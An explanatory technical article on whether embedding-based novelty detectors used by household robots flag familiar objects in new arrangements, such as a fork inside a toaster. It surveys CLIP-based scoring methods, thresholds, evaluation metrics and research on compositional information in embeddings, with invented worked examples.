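# Whether embedding-based novelty detectors notice new combinations of familiar household objects

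## New combinations of familiar objects, and how a detector scores novelty

A novelty detector is a program that compares a robot's camera images with a record of normal ones and raises an alarm when a new image differs too much. Robots need one because nobody can collect training data for every situation that can arise in a home. Researchers mostly call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those that a system's designers planned for or that the system has already handled. Many recent detectors compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes for an image, an image region or a text, with similar inputs getting similar lists.

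A household robot has worked in one kitchen for months, and its camera has often recorded a fork lying on the counter next to the toaster. One morning, the fork is standing in the toaster's slot. Every object in the image is familiar, and only the fork's position is new. If the robot is about to press the toaster's lever, it should stop. Whether it does depends on how much the fork's new position changes the image's embedding, and on how large a change is needed for the detector to flag the image as novel.

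### Five kinds of novelty

A detector can do well on one sort of novelty and fail on another, so it helps to keep five of them apart.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New object | The scene contains a kind of object absent from the record | A waffle iron stands on the counter for the first time |
| New look | Texture, lighting, viewpoint or room changes, while everything stays where it was | A yellow lamp lights the counter instead of daylight |
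| New co-occurrence | Familiar objects appear together for the first time | The toaster stands on the edge of the bathtub |
| New arrangement | Familiar objects that have appeared together now stand in a different relation | The fork is inside the toaster |
| New state | A familiar object is in an unfamiliar condition | A plate lies broken on the floor |

Whether a scene counts as a new co-occurrence or a new arrangement depends on the record. If the fork had always been in a drawer across the room, the same picture would be a new co-occurrence, and a list of which objects appear together would be enough to catch it. In the kitchen described above, the list would miss the new arrangement because it already includes "fork and toaster". Anyone testing a detector on new arrangements therefore has to check first that the objects appeared together in images in the record.

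Psychologists made similar distinctions long before embeddings existed. *Contextual Relabelling of Detected Objects* (2019) lists five relations between objects and scenes that Biederman and colleagues described: objects cover what is behind them, rest on surfaces, belong in some settings and not others, keep to certain positions, and have a familiar size. Later researchers grouped these into co-occurrence, spatial relations and scale. Scale matters little in a home because household objects do not change size, but the other two groups closely match new co-occurrence and new arrangement.

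Some image collections deliberately separate these kinds of combination. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) describes 15,773 test images from a simulated household, covering 36 classes of object. In 2,934 of them, the researchers lifted an object off its support and left it hanging in the air, which changes almost nothing except the arrangement. In another 1,453 they put the object on a surface where people would not expect it, and in 910 they did both. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) relies on co-occurrence instead, using indoor scenes with outdoor things such as fire hydrants and giraffes pasted into them. A detector that passes this second test may still miss the fork, because it can detect that a giraffe doesn't belong in a living room without using the giraffe's position.

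Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *CAVE* from 309 photographs and screenshots of everyday oddities, collected from four Reddit forums, plus 52 normal images. They sorted the oddities by whether something is wrongly present or missing, has an odd attribute, is in the wrong place relative to another object, breaks a pattern, or carries odd text. Odd attributes, wrong spatial relations and odd text were the most frequent. People use those forums to post things that annoy or confuse them, so these frequencies are poor evidence of how often a robot would meet each kind. But they do show that many of the things people find wrong in ordinary scenes involve arrangement or condition.

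### Semantic anomalies

In robotics, the dangerous cases are called semantic anomalies. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines a semantic anomaly as an input that is out of distribution for the system as a whole and that arises from an unusual, "tricky" combination of individually familiar observations. Its two examples come from Tesla cars. One car's autopilot disengaged when it met a truck carrying out-of-service traffic lights, and other cars braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. The researchers rebuilt both scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, to test their own detector. In neither case had the car's vision clearly misidentified the traffic lights or the stop sign. The error was in how the cars related the lights to the truck and the sign to the billboard.

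Later work on driving has kept this meaning. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) refer to contextually invalid or unusual combinations of familiar elements in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) refers to recognizable objects in unusual configurations.

Under the definition, a combination must be unusual and must also be the sort of thing that makes the robot fail. An embedding-based detector deals only with the first condition. A fork balanced across a cup, for example, may be a new arrangement but harmless. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore split the work into two stages. A fast detector flags whatever departs from past experience, and a slower language model then determines whether the departure calls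 for action. This system can tolerate some alarms about harmless arrangements, but a missed anomaly is worse because it never reaches the slower model.

The wider OOD literature uses "semantic anomaly detection" differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, uses the term for detecting inputs from a new class, meaning new objects. Its taxonomy divides changes into semantic shift, where the class is new, and covariate shift, where the domain or appearance is new. The fork in the toaster doesn't clearly fit either category. The survey also defines OOD detection with CLIP as finding images that belong to none of the class names a user has supplied. If the user's list includes "fork" and "toaster", the picture is in-distribution by definition, and a detector is correct not to flag it. A high score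 on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence of whether a detector notices new arrangements.

### From an image to a score

CLIP is the model behind many of these detectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. One network turns each image in a batch into an embedding, and a second turns each caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of true pairs become more similar and those of false pairs less so. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, and pairing every image with every other image's caption gave more than a billion false ones. CLIP only has to match whole captions to images, not reproduce their words. After training, the embedding of a toaster photograph lies close to that of the phrase "a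 photo of a toaster", and a user can compare images with words or with other images.

"Close" here means having a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, whatever their lengths, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Ronecker and colleagues used DINOv2, a model trained only on images, which produces 384 numbers for each of 256 small squares of an image.

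A detector also needs a nominal set to compare new images with. This is a collection of observations recorded in situations that the robot handled well. For the kitchen robot, it might hold 1,000 images from uneventful days. The detector computes their embeddings once and stores them. It then gives each new image an anomaly score, which is higher when the image looks less usual. In the simplest version, the score is the negative of the image's similarity to the closest stored image. An image with a similarity of 0.80 therefore scores −0.80, which is higher, and so more anomalous, than the −0.96 of an image with a similarity of 0.96.

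The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Builders rarely have examples of the anomalies they want to detect, so they usually set it from normal images alone. Elhafsi and colleagues set the thresholds of their comparison detectors at the 95% quantile of scores on normal driving, so 5% of the normal images scored above the threshold. With 1,000 kitchen images, that would be 50. Each image has to be scored with its own copy left out of the store, or it would match itself perfectly and score −1. Ronecker and colleagues left out the whole recording that an image came from, since neighbouring video frames look almost alike and would push the threshold too low.

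At two images a second, the rate at which Elhafsi and colleagues sampled their simulated car's camera, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal images would flag 360 of them an hour. Many would be near-copies, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but a household would still not put up with them for long. Builders therefore have good reason to raise the threshold, but each increase lets more anomalies through.

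### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a fixed threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines them in the usual way. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 12 of 20 anomalous scenes and 5 of 100 normal ones has rates of 60% and 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

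AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting one half. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal scenes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains.

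FPR95 is easy to misread because the "positives" are the normal images, both in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and in much of the literature since. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) describes FPR95 as the share of anomalies that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. A roboticist, for whom a positive is an alarm, would call those anomalies missed. In the roboticist's terms, 100% minus FPR95 is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

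Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a common detector that matches CLIP image embeddings against class names. On a standard benchmark, where the anomalies are photographs from quite different collections, it had an AUROC of 90.2% and an FPR95 of 37.6%. That FPR95 means it caught 62.4% of the anomalies while flagging 5% of normal images. On generated pictures of known objects with one part mounted in an impossible position, the same detector had an AUROC of 54.5% and an FPR95 of 95.5%, so it flagged 4.5% of the anomalies and 5% of the normal pictures. Misplaced parts of one object are not quite the same as a fork in a toaster, but the drop is large enough to make the toaster case worth testing.

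Even the better of those results would produce mostly false alarms in a home, where anomalies are rare. If one image in a thousand shows something wrong, 100,000 images contain 100 anomalies. A detector that catches 62.4% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal images would flag about 62 anomalies and 4,995 normal images, so only one alarm in 81 would be real. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Sinha and colleagues report accuracy at specific thresholds as well as AUROC because, they argue, a general measure of a score's quality may not capture how the score affects the whole robot.

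### The question in exact form

Now put the fork back in the toaster. Suppose the threshold is −0.90 and the detector returns these invented scores:

| Scene | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fork beside the toaster, daylight | −0.95 | no |
| Fork inside the toaster, daylight | −0.94 | no |
| Fork beside the toaster, yellow lamp | −0.88 | yes |
| Waffle iron on the counter | −0.81 | yes |

This detector would look good in a demonstration with a waffle iron. Its score rises slightly when the fork moves into the slot, so the embedding captures something about the change, but the lamp changes the score seven times as much. The builder can stop the lamp's false alarm by adding lamp-lit images to the nominal set or raising the threshold above −0.88, but neither remedy helps the detector flag the fork.

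The question is therefore whether an embedding-based detector, at a threshold that tolerates normal variation, scores a new arrangement or a new state above an ordinary scene with the same objects. Keeping the objects the same matters as much as the threshold. A high score may come from the wallpaper if a tester photographs the fork in the toaster in one kitchen and takes the normal images in another, or from the fork itself if no normal image contains one. Ronecker and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own results, where a detector that compared small squares of the image seemed to respond mainly to visual novelty. A fair test keeps the room, light, camera and objects fixed, moves the fork, and checks whether the score crosses the threshold.

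## What the detector compares a scene with

Moving the fork can raise the anomaly score only if it changes how well the image matches what the detector compares it with. A label-based detector compares the image with a written list of class names, such as "fork", "toaster" and "plate". A memory-based detector compares it with the stored embeddings of the nominal set. Both can use the same CLIP embeddings, but only the memory-based detector has a record of how the kitchen normally looks.

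### Matching a scene to a list of names

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed maximum concept matching, which Miyai and colleagues describe as a crucial baseline for detection with CLIP. It needs no training and no images of the home. The user writes a list of names, and CLIP's text network computes an embedding for each one from a sentence such as "this is a photo of a toaster". When an image arrives, the detector computes its cosine similarity to every sentence, converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and keeps the largest share:

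match = largest value of exp(sᵢ/τ) ÷ [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)]

Here sᵢ is the image's similarity to the i-th of n names, and exp is the exponential function. This conversion is called softmax. The builder chooses a positive temperature τ, and lower values exaggerate the differences between similarities. A high match indicates a normal image, so *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines the anomaly score as the negative of the match. The detector flags an image when its match falls below a threshold, typically set so that 95% of images of the listed classes exceed it.

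Softmax matters because CLIP's similarities lie close together. In an experiment with 100 class names, Ming and colleagues set the threshold for the largest similarity at about 0.26, but unknown objects had a similarity of about 0.23 even to their second-best name. Softmax measures how far the best name stands out from the rest. With 1,000 names, using softmax cut the share of unknown objects that the detector accepted as known from 69.1% to 42.7%.

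The following similarities are invented, but they lie in CLIP's usual range:

| Scene | Fork | Toaster | Plate | Match at τ = 0.01 | Match at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster in front, fork less visible | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.347 |
| Unknown object | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.337 |
| Fork and toaster equally visible | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.344 |

Dividing the top row's values by 0.01 gives 26, 28 and 18. The toaster's share is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2) + exp(−10)), or 0.88. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector correctly accepts this scene and flags the unknown object.

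The detector also flags the scene with the fork and toaster equally visible, but only because the two names fit equally well and each gets half of the total. If the similarities stay the same, the match is 0.50 whether the fork is in the toaster or beside it, so the detector would also flag the fork beside the toaster, which the robot sees every morning. Someone who tested only the fork in the toaster would count the alarm as a success.

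The alarm also depends on the temperature, τ, which Ming and colleagues set to 1 in most of their experiments. At that setting, the scene with both objects ranks as more normal than the unknown object, and a threshold of 0.34 separates them correctly. The match is roughly (1 + d)/n, where n is the number of names and d is the gap between the highest similarity and the average over all names. With a long list, a second familiar object hardly changes this gap. For example, if the list has 100 names and every absent object has a similarity of 0.18, a toaster alone at 0.28 gives a gap of 0.099. Adding an equally visible fork reduces the gap to 0.098.

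Sliding the fork into the toaster slot may even make the scene look more normal to the detector. The slot hides part of the fork, so the scene's similarity to "fork" might fall from 0.26 to 0.25 while its similarity to "toaster" stays at 0.28. At τ = 0.01, the match to "toaster" would then rise from 0.88 to 0.95.

Ming and colleagues also proved that softmax reduces the number of unknown objects a detector accepts, if the temperature is high enough. Their proof assumes that an anomalous image matches all the names below the best one about equally well, meaning that its second-best similarity exceeds the average over those names by less than a small margin. They estimated this margin at 0.03 in one experiment. For the scene with both objects, the second-best similarity is 0.28 and the average of 0.28 and 0.18 is 0.23, so the difference is 0.05. The proof therefore doesn't cover anomalies that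 consist of two familiar objects.

### Longer lists and "no" prompts

Later methods also compare the scene with negative labels, which are names of things that should trigger an alarm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to find these labels in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*. NegLabel takes words from large text collections and selects them by their distance from the familiar names. EOE uses a language model to generate names of things that look like a familiar class, so it might add "waffle iron" if "toaster" is a familiar name. Both should help detect a waffle iron on the counter, but a fork in a toaster still matches "fork" and "toaster" better than any of the added names.

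A builder could add the phrase "a fork in a toaster", but would then have to think of each dangerous arrangement in advance, which a novelty detector is supposed to make unnecessary. Adding the phrase also works only if CLIP gives it a clearly different embedding from "a fork beside a toaster".

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, used negation instead. They found that ordinary CLIP could not reliably match pictures of dogs and cats with sentences about a photo without a dog or without a cat, so they trained a second text network on "no" sentences. For each name on the list, CLIPN produces a "yes" and a "no" probability that add up to 1. Under one decision rule, the detector raises an alarm if the best-matching name has a "no" probability above one half. Under the other, the "no" probabilities lower each name's score and create an extra "unknown" class,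 and the detector raises an alarm if that class scores highest. A picture of a toaster with a fork in it contains both objects, so a CLIPN that works as intended gives "yes" the higher probability for both "toaster" and "fork".

*GL-MCM* (2023) adds a second match, computed on local regions of the image. This could remove the false alarm in the example above, since one region would mostly show the fork and another the toaster. Each region would then clearly match one name, and the scene would look normal however the objects were arranged.

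Names can also describe an object's state. Miyai and colleagues report that methods for industrial inspection compare an image with phrases such as "normal [class]" and "anomalous [class]", often in many wordings. Such phrases could help detect a broken plate, but CLIP learned mainly to recognize what a picture shows, not what condition an object is in, and a defect often appears in only a small part of the image. Many of the newer methods therefore train extra layers or prompts on images from other inspection datasets.

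### Why the fork in the toaster counts as normal

These detectors accept the fork in the toaster because both objects are on the household's list of names, and detection with CLIP counts an image as an anomaly only if it shows something that isn't on the list. Miyai and colleagues explain that the list sets the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar because CLIP's knowledge is too broad for its training data to set it.

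Benchmarks reflect the same definition. Li and colleagues note that researchers usually treat one image collection as normal and use others that share no classes with it as anomalies. An earlier survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), also states that in most tasks the anomalies should share no labels with the training data. Such benchmarks therefore never include familiar objects in an unfamiliar relation as anomalies.

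When familiar classes changed in appearance, some researchers used to leave the images out of their tests, and others treated them as anomalies. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that this contradicts a main goal of machine learning, coping with conditions that differ from training. They introduced the rule that a detector should accept familiar classes under new lighting, contrast or viewpoints but reject new classes. In one of their benchmarks, a detector built on handwritten digits has to accept photographed house numbers and reject pictures of clothing. In another, a detector built on chest X-rays from one source has to accept X-rays from other hospitals. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark suite, adopted the rule, with the example that a model should still recognize a blurry dog as a dog.

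The rule sorts images by the classes they contain, so it counts a counter lit by a yellow lamp as normal, which suits a household. But it also counts a fork in a toaster as normal, because both objects are familiar. A builder who wants a detector to ignore the lamp and flag the fork can't use such a benchmark to check whether it does both.

Detectors don't follow the rule closely in practice either. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detection algorithms and found that none could reject most new classes without also rejecting many images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed, including images the model had classified correctly. So a detector can leave the fork unflagged by definition and still wrongly flag the lamp.

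### Matching a scene to stored scenes

A memory-based detector compares the new image with whole scenes, rather than checking its objects against a preset list on which a fork counts as normal. None of those scenes shows a fork in the toaster's slot, so the detector can flag the image as novel if the embedding captures the difference.

The simplest score uses only the most similar stored image. A top-k score uses the k most similar ones, often by averaging:

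score = −(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) ÷ k

Here c₁ to cₖ are the k highest cosine similarities between the new embedding and the stored ones. Averaging them reduces the effect of odd images in the store. If somebody once held a fork just above the toaster while the robot was recording, the picture of the fork in the slot might have similarities of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.89 to its three nearest neighbours, while a picture from an ordinary morning has 0.96, 0.96 and 0.95. With k = 1, the fork picture scores −0.97 and looks more normal than the ordinary one, at −0.96. With k = 3, it scores −0.92 and looks more anomalous than the ordinary one, at about −0.957.

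Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scaled every embedding to length 1 and used only the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) describes a version that averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so distance and similarity rank the neighbours in the same order. For example, a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2.

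A larger k can make rare but harmless scenes look unusual. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for 50,000 training images in ten classes. In a store of 1,000 kitchen images, k = 50 would make every scene the robot had recorded fewer than fifty times look unusual, including a monthly baking day. Sinha and colleagues, who embedded written descriptions of scenes rather than images, found that k = 3, 5 and 10 all worked well. With k = 1, their detector did poorly for most models when the store covered few of the normal situations. When the store covered all of them, the choice of score mattered much less.

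### Allowing for normal variation

Nearest-neighbour scores treat a change in any direction of the embedding space alike. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures a change relative to how much normal images vary in that direction:

distance = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)]

Here e is the new embedding, μ is the average of the stored embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The raised T turns a column into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides each entry's difference from the average by that entry's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

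Mahalanobis distance could rank the fork as more unusual than the lamp, even if ordinary distance ranks the lamp higher. Suppose lighting moves the kitchen's embeddings along one direction with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the position of cutlery moves them along another with a standard deviation of 0.01. The yellow lamp shifts an image by 0.10 along the lighting direction, and the fork in the slot shifts it by 0.03 along the cutlery direction. The lamp's change is more than three times as large by ordinary distance, but the lamp scores 1 and the fork scores 3 by Mahalanobis distance.

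The reversal requires a nominal set in which lighting varies a lot and the position of cutlery varies little. In a household that leaves forks all over the counter, the standard deviation for fork position would be larger and the fork's score lower. The embedding must also encode the fork's position along a direction that other normal changes have little effect on.

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. One version of CLIP produces embeddings with 512 entries, so the matrix has 131,328 different values, and 1,000 kitchen images are a small sample for estimating them. With fewer than 512 images, the matrix has no inverse. The distance also suits embeddings that form a single bell-shaped cloud. A kitchen may produce separate clusters for breakfast, dinner and night, and an image halfway between two of them could lie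 close to the overall average without resembling any stored scene. A common remedy is to use a separate average for each class, but Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings they tested failed a test for the bell shape even within a class.

Ming and colleagues compared this class-by-class version with maximum concept matching, which matches images to class names, using the same CLIP image network for both. Maximum concept matching was better at detecting anomalies from new classes, with an average AUROC of 90.8% against 73.1%. But a builder who chose it for that reason would have a detector that treats a fork in a toaster as normal.

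Yang and colleagues dealt with changes of appearance differently. Their score takes the log-probability of the image's high-level features, which mix content and style, and subtracts the log-probability of the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer responses, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, the style part cancels out. A yellow lamp should affect both terms, but a moved fork hardly changes averages over the whole image, so the subtraction might keep a signal about arrangement if the high-level features contain one. Their benchmarks tested the score only with new classes.

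### Measuring what is left over

A subspace score starts from the directions in which the stored embeddings vary most. Together these directions form a principal subspace, much as two directions form a flat sheet in a room. The detector splits a new embedding into a part inside the subspace and a remainder at right angles to it, and the length of the remainder, the residual, is the anomaly score:

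residual = √(eᵀ R Rᵀ e)

The columns of R are the directions outside the subspace. If the stored embeddings vary only in their first two entries, the new embedding (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) has a residual of 0.2, its third entry. A fork in the toaster would raise the residual if it moved the embedding out of the subspace, but would leave it unchanged if it only moved the embedding to a new position within the subspace.

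A different team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined this residual with a classifier's output. A classifier produces a number called a logit for each known class, and a higher logit means stronger recognition. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α and adds the result as the logit of an imaginary "unknown" class:

score = exp(α × residual) ÷ [exp(α × residual) + exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₙ)]

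The logits of the n known classes are l₁ to lₙ. The constant α scales the imaginary logit so that its average over the training images equals the average of the highest real logit. The team added the class logits because the residual alone doesn't reflect which class an image resembles. They thought this was why the residual gave weaker results on fine-grained differences between species.

Including the class logits in ViM's score can be a drawback when a scene contains two familiar objects. Suppose the imaginary logit and the toaster's logit are both 6, and all others are negligible. The score is then 1/2. If a fork with a logit of 6 also appears and the residual stays the same, the score falls to 1/3. The second familiar object makes the scene look more normal, so the new arrangement has to raise the residual to get back to the earlier score. Anyone building a detector for new arrangements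 should therefore test the plain residual as well as ViM.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores and found that the best ones depended on the network's embeddings and on how far the anomalies were from the normal data. Residual-based scores were among the best for one type of network, while other scores did better in other cases. The anomalies came from other image collections, so even for a similar type of network, the results provide little evidence about new combinations of familiar objects, such as a fork in a toaster.

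### What the threshold guarantees

All of these scores need a threshold, which builders usually set at a quantile of the nominal scores, such as 95%. With 20 images, that is the 19th-lowest score. If 19 images score between −0.99 and −0.93 and the last scores −0.89 because the blinds were down, the threshold is −0.93 and one image in 20 scores above it.

This procedure fixes the false alarm rate on the nominal set. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold the same way and calls the chosen rate the type 1 error, the statistical term for a false alarm. The rate holds for future images only if they resemble the stored ones, so a rate fixed on images recorded in summer may not hold on dark winter mornings.

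The procedure doesn't measure misses, because its calculation includes no anomalies. Suppose two embedding models both lead to a threshold of −0.93. The fork in the toaster scores −0.91 with one model and −0.95 with the other. Only the first detector raises an alarm, yet both flag exactly 5% of the nominal images. A detector that assigned scores at random could also be set to flag 5% of nominal images, and it would then catch about 5% of anomalies.

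Sinha and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, could provide precise guarantees on false alarms or misses, but leave this to future work. A guarantee on misses would need a sample of anomalies and would hold only for anomalies like those in the sample, so a sample of waffle irons would give no guarantee about forks in toasters.

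## What image embeddings record about arrangement and state

A threshold can separate two scenes only if their embeddings differ. When a fork moves from the counter into the toaster, CLIP's embedding may hardly change. The words "fork" and "toaster" are usually enough to pick out the right picture in a training batch, so training does little to make the model record how the two objects are arranged.

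### The bag-of-words debate

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that models such as CLIP often behave like a bag of words, treating a picture or a sentence as an unordered collection of concepts. Their test gives CLIP an image and two captions with the same words in a different order. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, the wrong caption is "a blue square and an orange triangle". A model that only lists concepts scores both captions equally and picks the right one half the time.

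*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) repeated the test on computer-generated pictures of two coloured objects. CLIP chose the right caption for 56% of the pictures of simple shapes, and for 51% and 50% of the pictures in two sets showing animals. On the real photographs in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark, where guessing gives 50%, a smaller CLIP model scored 63% both on questions about attributes and on questions about relations.

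A failure on this test can come from the image embedding, the text embedding or the match between them. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore tested the image embedding alone with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. They trained one probe per object and left CLIP unchanged. The probe for cubes, for example, predicted the cube's colour from the embedding of a picture with a cube and one other object. The test pictures showed pairs missing from the training pictures, such as a brown cube with a red cylinder when brown cubes had appeared only with other objects in training.

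The probes identified the right colour or texture in 96% of cases for the shapes and in 99% and 95% for the two sets of animals. Guessing would give 12%, 25% and 12%, but a probe could beat guessing without any information about which object had which colour. If an embedding of the shapes recorded only the two colours present, a probe would be right whenever the colours matched, one time in eight, and half the time otherwise, or 56% overall. The researchers also trained a network to list the colours in a picture without linking them to objects, and probes on its embeddings reached 66%. The gap between 66% and 96% is the evidence that CLIP links colours to objects.

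Another of their experiments comes closer to the household problem. Each picture was full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. Both kinds of picture therefore contained the same concepts: red, green, sphere and cube. A linear classifier still detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in pictures of up to 35 objects, while matching the same pictures to captions was no more accurate than guessing. However, half of the classifier's 800 training pictures contained the red sphere, an advantage that a novelty detector lacks.

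These results indicate that the loss is mainly in the match between image and text. As a check, the team multiplied CLIP's text embeddings by a trained matrix and changed nothing else. This raised accuracy on the caption test for shapes from 58% to 95%.

Two findings limit how far this applies to a kitchen. In pictures of shapes, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% as the number of objects rose towards ten, partly because a probe had to identify every colour when a picture contained several cubes. On shapes from another research group, the matrix reached 94.3% when every combination of colour and object appeared somewhere in the training pictures, but when some combinations, such as a brown cube, never appeared, it scored 1.3% on them. The matrix did not generalise from familiar combinations to the new ones that a novelty detector is meant to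 catch.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, attribute the failure to a deeper cause, the geometry of the embedding space. They imagine an ideal CLIP that puts every embedding in the best possible position. The embedding of a picture of two objects should be similar to each object's embedding and dissimilar to all others, so its best position is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1. An attribute adds a small step in the direction of its own text embedding. A red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball then both become car + ball + red + black, so no probe could tell their embeddings apart.

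From this, Kang and colleagues infer that retraining CLIP or re-projecting its embeddings cannot solve the problem. But Koishigarina and colleagues did solve the colour problem with a re-projection, by multiplying the text embeddings by a matrix. The weak step in the proof is where it replaces its original requirement with a stronger one. The original requires only that a picture's embedding be more similar to those of the objects it shows than to those of absent ones. An embedding can meet this requirement and still have a small extra part that records which object has which colour. The proof then requires the similarity to the objects shown to be as high as possible, which rules out any such part. Real CLIP embeddings evidently have one. The argument does explain why it should be small, since a larger part would make the picture's embedding less similar to those of the objects in it.

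### A relation that a probe finds and a distance misses

A probe can detect a small extra part of a scene's embedding, but that part may be far too small to change the distance between embeddings noticeably. Writing the embedding as a sum helps show how small its effect on distance is.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of embeddings decomposable if the embedding of every combination is the sum of one vector per component. The embedding of "a green bike" would then be a vector for "green" plus a vector for "bike", plus an average shared by all the phrases. Equivalently, the difference between two embeddings depends only on what changed, so the step from "a red bike" to "a blue bike" must equal the step from "a red house" to "a blue house".

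CLIP's text embeddings can be approximated by sums of a smaller set of vectors. Trager and colleagues tested this on photographs with labels such as "sliced apple", replacing the embeddings of 28,175 captions with sums of only 360 vectors. The share of photographs that CLIP matched to exactly the right label rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, so the sums kept the information this task needed. Most of their tests used captions. For images, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) report in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that models keep most of their original performance when a method breaks their image embeddings into contributions from separate concepts. But many benchmarks test only whether a model recognizes what a picture contains, so a model could lose information about how objects are related and still do well on them.

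Now suppose that each image of the kitchen is a sum of five vectors, all at right angles to one another:

- The room, the fork and the toaster contribute one vector each, of length 1.
- The relation between fork and toaster contributes a vector of length 0.2, with a different direction for "beside" and "inside".
- Everything that varies from frame to frame, such as light and small camera movements, contributes a vector of length 0.3 in a direction that no other frame shares.

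These lengths are invented, but they make the consequences easy to calculate. The squared length of a scene's embedding is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 3.13. The cosine similarity between two scenes is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share, divided by 3.13. If the nominal set contains a frame with the fork beside the toaster, new images compare with it as follows:

| New image | Parts shared with the stored frame | Similarity |
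|---|---|---|
| Fork beside the toaster again | Room, fork, toaster, relation (3.04) | 0.971 |
| Fork inside the toaster | Room, fork, toaster (3.00) | 0.958 |
| Unknown object in place of the fork | Room, toaster (2.00) | 0.639 |

The unknown object lowers the similarity by 0.332, which is 26 times as much as the 0.013 from moving the fork. If every normal frame varied by exactly 0.3, a threshold between 0.958 and 0.971 could still detect the moved fork. But a normal frame that varies by 0.42, perhaps because of a shadow on the counter, also has a similarity of 0.958. Clutter makes the moved fork even harder to detect, because moving it lowers the similarity by less than 0.004 when ten familiar objects are in view instead of two.

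A probe has a much easier task because it can ignore the room, the fork and the toaster and measure only how far an embedding extends in the direction that stands for "inside". That value is 0.2 for the fork in the toaster and 0 for the fork beside it. If the frame-to-frame variation spreads evenly over the 512 directions of a CLIP embedding, the variation in each direction is about 0.3/√512, or 0.013. The 0.2 difference is 15 times as large, so the probe would almost never be wrong. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on the same embedding whose cosine similarity barely changes.

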